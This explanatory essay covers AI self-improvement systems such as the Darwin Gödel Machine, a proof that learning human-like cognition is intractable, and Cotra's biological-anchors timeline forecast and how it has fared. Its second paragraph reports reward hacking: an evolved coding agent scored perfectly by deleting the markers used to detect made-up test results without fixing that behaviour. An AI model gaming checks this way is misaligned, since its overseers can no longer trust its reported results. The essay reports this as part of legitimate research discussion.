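The Darwin Gödel Machine, published by Jenny Zhang and colleagues the same month, evolves a programming agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit code and run tests. The agent rewrites this software, including the part it uses to make such changes, while the language model stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

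The agent's useful inventions included better tools for editing files and a habit of producing several solutions before choosing one. It also learned to cheat when the researchers rewarded versions for not making up the results of tests that had never been run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results, without fixing the behaviour.

Later systems have needed fewer candidate programs or have been able to rewrite more of their own code. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in September 2025, found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after trying about 150 programs. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues introduced Hyperagents, which extend the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system also rewrite the procedure it uses to decide how to improve itself.

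Using a language model saves so many trials because its suggestions already resemble working programs. Suppose an improvement requires one particular new line of 20 characters, each chosen from 100 possibilities. Random typing would need about 100^20, or 10^40, attempts, which is Baum's upper estimate for the number of creatures that have ever lived. A language model whose suggestions fit the problem might produce the line within a few thousand attempts. Better models reduce the number further. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions, whereas its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, typically needed millions.

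Acquiring that knowledge took far more computation than using it does. If each suggestion takes 10,000 tokens from a model like Kimi K2, a thousand suggestions take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Training Kimi K2 on more than 10 trillion tokens took at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three million times as much.

AlphaEvolve starts with an existing language model, so it does not show that intelligence can evolve from scratch in a few thousand trials. This hardly matters for building a more capable machine today, because developers can also start with an existing model and use it to search for a better one, without repeating the search that led to it. The main limit is then scoring. AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can check each answer, and nobody has an equally reliable automatic test for general intelligence.

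### A proof that learning is intractable

Some researchers think no search of this kind can succeed, however good its suggestions are. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a mathematical proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could perform it.

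In the proof, a hypothetical engineer can use any learning method and can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as a person might in new situations. The program only has to do this slightly more often than one that responds at random. The proof is about how hard such a program is to find, assuming that one exists.

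Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for creating human-like AI through learning would also solve a large class of problems called NP-hard, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe none exists. Because the proof allows any learning method, it would rule out evolutionary algorithms as well as gradient descent. They conclude that human-like AI will not be built this way, and that today's systems are at best "decoys" that resemble human thought.

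Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, arguing that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible collection of situations and responses. Human behaviour is only one such collection, and it may be much easier to learn than the hardest ones.

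A method that could learn from any collection of examples would have to be able to break encryption. Suppose each situation is a number, and the right response is that number encrypted with a secret key. A short program containing the key would get every answer right, but finding that program from examples would mean breaking the code. A method for learning human behaviour would not have to do this unless human behaviour is as thoroughly scrambled as an encrypted message.

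Guerzhoy's objection seems correct. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally rule out machines learning to recognise handwritten digits, which they have done well for decades. Language models also predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is a small part of human behaviour, but they would need to show that the rest is harder to learn in the way their proof requires.

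Guerzhoy describes two obstacles to repairing the proof. First, it would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough for mathematicians to work out which collections of examples count. Second, every real learning method finds some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks, for example, are often designed on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. A repaired proof would have to show that no such built-in assumption makes human behaviour tractable to learn, but natural selection did produce brains that learn it in childhood.

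## Forecasts built on these estimates, and how they have fared

If a machine can learn human-level intelligence given enough computation, forecasters can estimate when this will happen from the amount of computation required and how fast computing gets cheaper. Moravec tried this in 1976 and expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent computing power within ten years. The best-known modern attempt is Cotra's 2020 report, which used quantities from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and projected that a company could afford it around 2050.

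### Six estimates of the cost

Cotra called her estimates biological anchors. She gave each one a middle value and a weight, which is the probability that it is about right:

| Anchor | What training would take | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | a brain-sized network, with examples lasting about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
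| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | a brain-sized network, with examples lasting about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | a brain-sized network, with examples lasting about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

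The remaining 10 per cent is the probability that even evolution's total would be too little. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

The three network anchors have 65 per cent of the weight, and they rely much more on the size premise than on the search premise. For these, as for the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s, in case human designs are less efficient than nature's. Based on existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, twice the number of synapses in the human cortex and 300 times the number of parameters in Kimi K2.

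Larger networks also need more training examples. Cotra estimated the number as 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8, which comes to 6.5 × 10^14 for this model, or about two examples per parameter.

She was least sure how long each training example would have to last. She called this the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Trainers can correct a text-predicting model after every word, but they might need months to find out whether a model is good at running a company.

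People learn new skills with far less practice than networks need. Cotra thought natural selection had probably produced this ability, and selection depends on how an animal fares over months or years. If engineers have to train the same ability into a model, each training example might need to last as long. But many long tasks consist of short ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Cotra, gives the example of an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence might write the whole essay by repeating that step.

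The average length of an example depends heavily on the mixture of tasks. Suppose tasks come in ten lengths, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. If 80 per cent of the examples have the shortest length, 80 per cent of the rest have the next shortest, and so on, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If the share at each stage is 20 per cent instead, the average is 4.4 years.

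### From computation to a year

For the medium-horizon anchor, a typical example lasts 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours:

10^16 FLOP/s × 32,000 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 examples = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra used a range for each factor instead of a single number, and the median of her results was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. She thought a dollar could buy at most about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, a training run of that size would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the world's yearly economic output.

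She expected three trends to close the gap:

- The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest national economy, which would grow by 3 per cent a year.
- A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and twice as much every 2.5 years after that.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

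The table works these through for the medium-horizon anchor, with algorithms halving the requirement every three years from 2020 and an American economy of $21 trillion in that year:

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
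| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2047 | $470 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^31 |

The training run becomes affordable in 2046. Cotra made this calculation for all six anchors, using the full range of each, then weighted and combined the results. According to Epoch AI's summary, the probability of transformative AI was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

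On the same assumptions, the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable around 2074. Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve, which might make the date later. The evolution anchor's total is over three million times the medium-horizon figure, but it delays the date by only 28 years because computing power grows exponentially under these assumptions.

### Objections to the method

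The blogger nostalgebraist objected to this dependence on exponential growth. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast and its critics in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He summarises nostalgebraist's view as saying that Cotra's model merely restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name for the falling price of computing in general. If prices keep falling for long enough, any amount of computation becomes affordable, even the absurd amount needed to replay evolution.

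Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit Earth first. This isn't a very good answer, because large meteors are rare, while chips may well approach physical limits this century. A better answer would check how much the forecasts depend on computing getting cheaper. If it had stopped getting cheaper in 2025 and the other trends had continued, the medium-horizon date would move from 2046 to 2069, and the evolution date from 2074 to 2127. So nostalgebraist was right about evolution's total, which is out of reach this century without steady progress in hardware, but the medium-horizon estimate depends less on that progress.

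Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The computation that intelligence needs depends on the method used, which nobody knows yet, so he thought little about it could be inferred from the brain's figures. Alexander compares this with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could build by 1920, a date that no calculation based on the muscle power of birds would have predicted. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. According to Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

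Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism addressed assumptions about how people would develop AI that Cotra had explicitly not made. He also wrote a defence whose title states his position, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Epoch AI similarly calls the date when training one giant model becomes affordable a "soft upper bound", because that method is brute force and AI will arrive earlier if researchers find a cleverer one.

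That reply supports the ceiling, the claim that this much computation would be enough, but it doesn't justify a median. If 2050 is the latest likely date and an unknown method could bring it forward, the median should be earlier than 2050. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to the median, which is the date most people remember. Alexander thinks that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by 2026. But he credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for earlier dates, that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would have decades to look for better ones.

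Jennifer Lin's objection to simulated evolution also applies here, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters might have enough computation but still lack something else it needs, such as the brain's ability to rewire itself.

Cotra allowed for this with the 10 per cent she reserved. She thought 25 per cent was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50. Karnofsky adds that a missing ingredient makes the forecast too early only if researchers can't find it within a few decades. He was also unimpressed by the record of people who said that AI lacked true understanding, because they had failed to predict which tasks would prove difficult. Developments since 2020 mostly support his view, since language models have learned to prove theorems and write programs without any obvious change in their basic components. But their parameters usually stay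 fixed after training, and Cotra herself thought transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills on the job as efficiently as a person. If that requires something today's networks lack, Lin will have been right on the most important point.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the forecast was overconfident. Cotra had used a wide range for the computation needed but single fixed values for how fast computing prices fall and how fast algorithms improve. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the computation needed, which covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the trends. She had acknowledged this, and she published a spreadsheet in which anyone could change the numbers. However, the spreadsheet's default numbers gave very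 little chance of AI by 2030, partly because they included no uncertainty about the trends.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Hobbhahn had picked out the right numbers. Alexander's retrospective relies on John Crox's 2025 review, which compared Cotra's trends with data from Epoch AI. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. If a company uses twice as much computing and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

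Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, those rates compound to a 600-fold and a 140,000-fold increase, respectively.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was 3.0. Dividing the totals by these rates shows that computing itself grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, against the 2.8 she expected. Her estimates were therefore too low by a factor of 2.3 a year for algorithms and 1.3 for computing. Alexander finds her close on both spending and prices, which is impressive given that she wrote before the boom in data centres. Part of the remaining gap arose because companies also lengthened their training runs, which she had not included.

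Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on something nobody has built yet.

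Her adjustment was reasonable but turned out to be in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is plenty left to discover, than on easy ones. Even without the adjustment, her estimate would have been too low, since halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. It would be easy to make the same mistake today with a different benchmark.

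Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given a similar account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do.

The yearly rate for algorithms is less certain than it looks, though. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Some of the gains Epoch AI attributes to better algorithms may therefore have depended on companies also buying more chips. If spending slowed, the yearly rate of 3.0 might also fall.

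If the only change to the worked example is that algorithms improve by a factor of 3.0 a year from 2020 on, the medium-horizon date moves from 2046 to 2032. Crox's corrected forecast is 2030. He used Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research and gave 2043 with the old inputs.

Experienced forecasters did no better than Cotra overall. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, estimated several of the same trends. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, a figure that was already too low when Hadshar wrote, and expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after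 that. They were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.5 times a year. Their own forecast was more sceptical than the model's result, with a 3.75 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

The 2030 estimate comes from the same kind of model with better inputs, and it remains unconfirmed because transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived. Her original forecast has not been refuted either, since it gave the years up to 2030 a small probability. But one of its inputs was wrong by enough to move the median about twenty years.

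The anchors themselves have been tested less. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with examples lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast date. So the evolution figure contributed very little to the forecast, though much of the argument was about it.

He also argues that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, in which each training example lasts seconds, because METR's tests show models already completing tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, which METR measures, with how long each training example must last, which is Cotra's horizon. A model could learn mostly from short examples and still complete long tasks, as in Karnofsky's example of the essay, and Cotra listed this as one way training might take less compute. If anything, success on day-long tasks is therefore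 weak evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

### Training compute in 2026

Actual training runs provide a more direct comparison. We can set the limit of 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gives for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable, against the two quantities that Cotra took straight from biology:

- Evolution: 10^41 ÷ 10^26 = 10^15, so the models used at least a million billion times less.
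- One lifetime: 10^26 ÷ 10^24 = 100, so the models used at most a hundred times more.

Training one of these models took no more computation than the brains of a hundred people perform by age 32. If the brain's computing speed is at the top of Carlsmith's range, a single brain performs 10^26 FLOP by that age.

The word "most" leaves out some models, possibly the largest. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more. He works with a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would still be 300 trillion times less than evolution's total. Even a model trained with a thousand times Nesov's figure would fall short by a factor of more than 100 billion.

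According to the same discussion, Anthropic clarified that the limit covers all of a model's training, including the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. The low figure therefore doesn't come from leaving out part of the training.

The middle estimates in Cotra's table assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with 2026 models requires adjusting for algorithmic progress. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year for six years, they improved about 730-fold, and 10^26 FLOP now achieves what 7 × 10^28 FLOP would have achieved in 2020. That is above her middle estimate for the lifetime anchor, 10^28, but only about 1/140 of the estimate for the short-horizon anchor and 1/400,000 of the one for the medium-horizon anchor.

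AI models have now been trained with more compute than Cotra's lowest anchor without transforming the economy, which fits her decision to give that anchor only 5 per cent. But they can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, using a small fraction of the compute that her favoured anchors imply transformative AI will need. Either the abilities they still lack require far more compute, or those anchors are too high.

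### What the models inherit

People who hold the search premise mainly reply that these comparisons leave out most of the search effort behind language models, because the models are built using human text, algorithms and judgement. On this view, a language model mostly learns from the results of evolution's search instead of repeating it.

We can put rough numbers on the inheritance. Kimi K2's 10 trillion training tokens are about 7.5 trillion words. If each word took one second to write, the writers' brains did this much computation while writing them:

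7.5 × 10^12 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is already more than most Claude models took to train. But the writers also relied on what they had learned earlier in life, much of it from people who had learned it from others. To include all of that, we can count every human brain that has ever existed. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and if each had used a brain for 32 years, the total would be 10^11 × 10^24 = 10^35 FLOP. This far overestimates what went into the text, because it includes every hour people spent walking, cooking or asleep.

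Even so, it is a million times smaller than evolution's total of 10^41. Human culture, including the invention of gradient descent and computers, can therefore account for only a tiny part of that total. Nearly all the rest comes from animals that lived before humans, and it influences a language model only indirectly, by having produced brains capable of writing.

How much this helps the search premise depends on which version of the premise someone defends. If the premise only sets an upper bound on the search needed, models trained with little compute never counted against it, because finding something with a small search doesn't show that a large one would have failed.

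The inheritance argument preserves one version of the floor, which is that producing intelligence takes an enormous search when there is nothing intelligent to learn from. A student who learns calculus in a year has not shown that Newton's predecessors could have invented it in a year. Similarly, training a model on human writing in a few months doesn't show how long it would take to produce intelligence in a world without people.

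But the argument doesn't show that engineers must carry out such a search themselves, which is the version of the claim that matters to them. A student can learn calculus without repeating the centuries of mathematics that came before it, and companies likewise already have the text and the algorithms. Someone could still claim that this inheritance extends only as far as what people have written down, and that going further would require a large search. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 make this harder to believe, since no one had written them down.

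The argument removes some of the evidence against the claim about starting from nothing, but it gives no reason to believe the claim. The only evidence left is the single case of life on Earth.

A real test would have to exclude human examples. Cotra sketched one in which many copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, with each round lasting several years of the model's experience. She hoped this might recreate the pressure that made our ancestors more intelligent, when being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours helped in finding allies and defeating enemies. OpenAI tried something similar on a very small scale in 2019, when teams of simulated agents played many games of hide-and-seek and developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. If a larger version produced human-level intelligence, the computation it used would be a new upper limit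 on what a search from scratch requires. If it failed, the reason might be that the simulated world was too simple to reward thinking.
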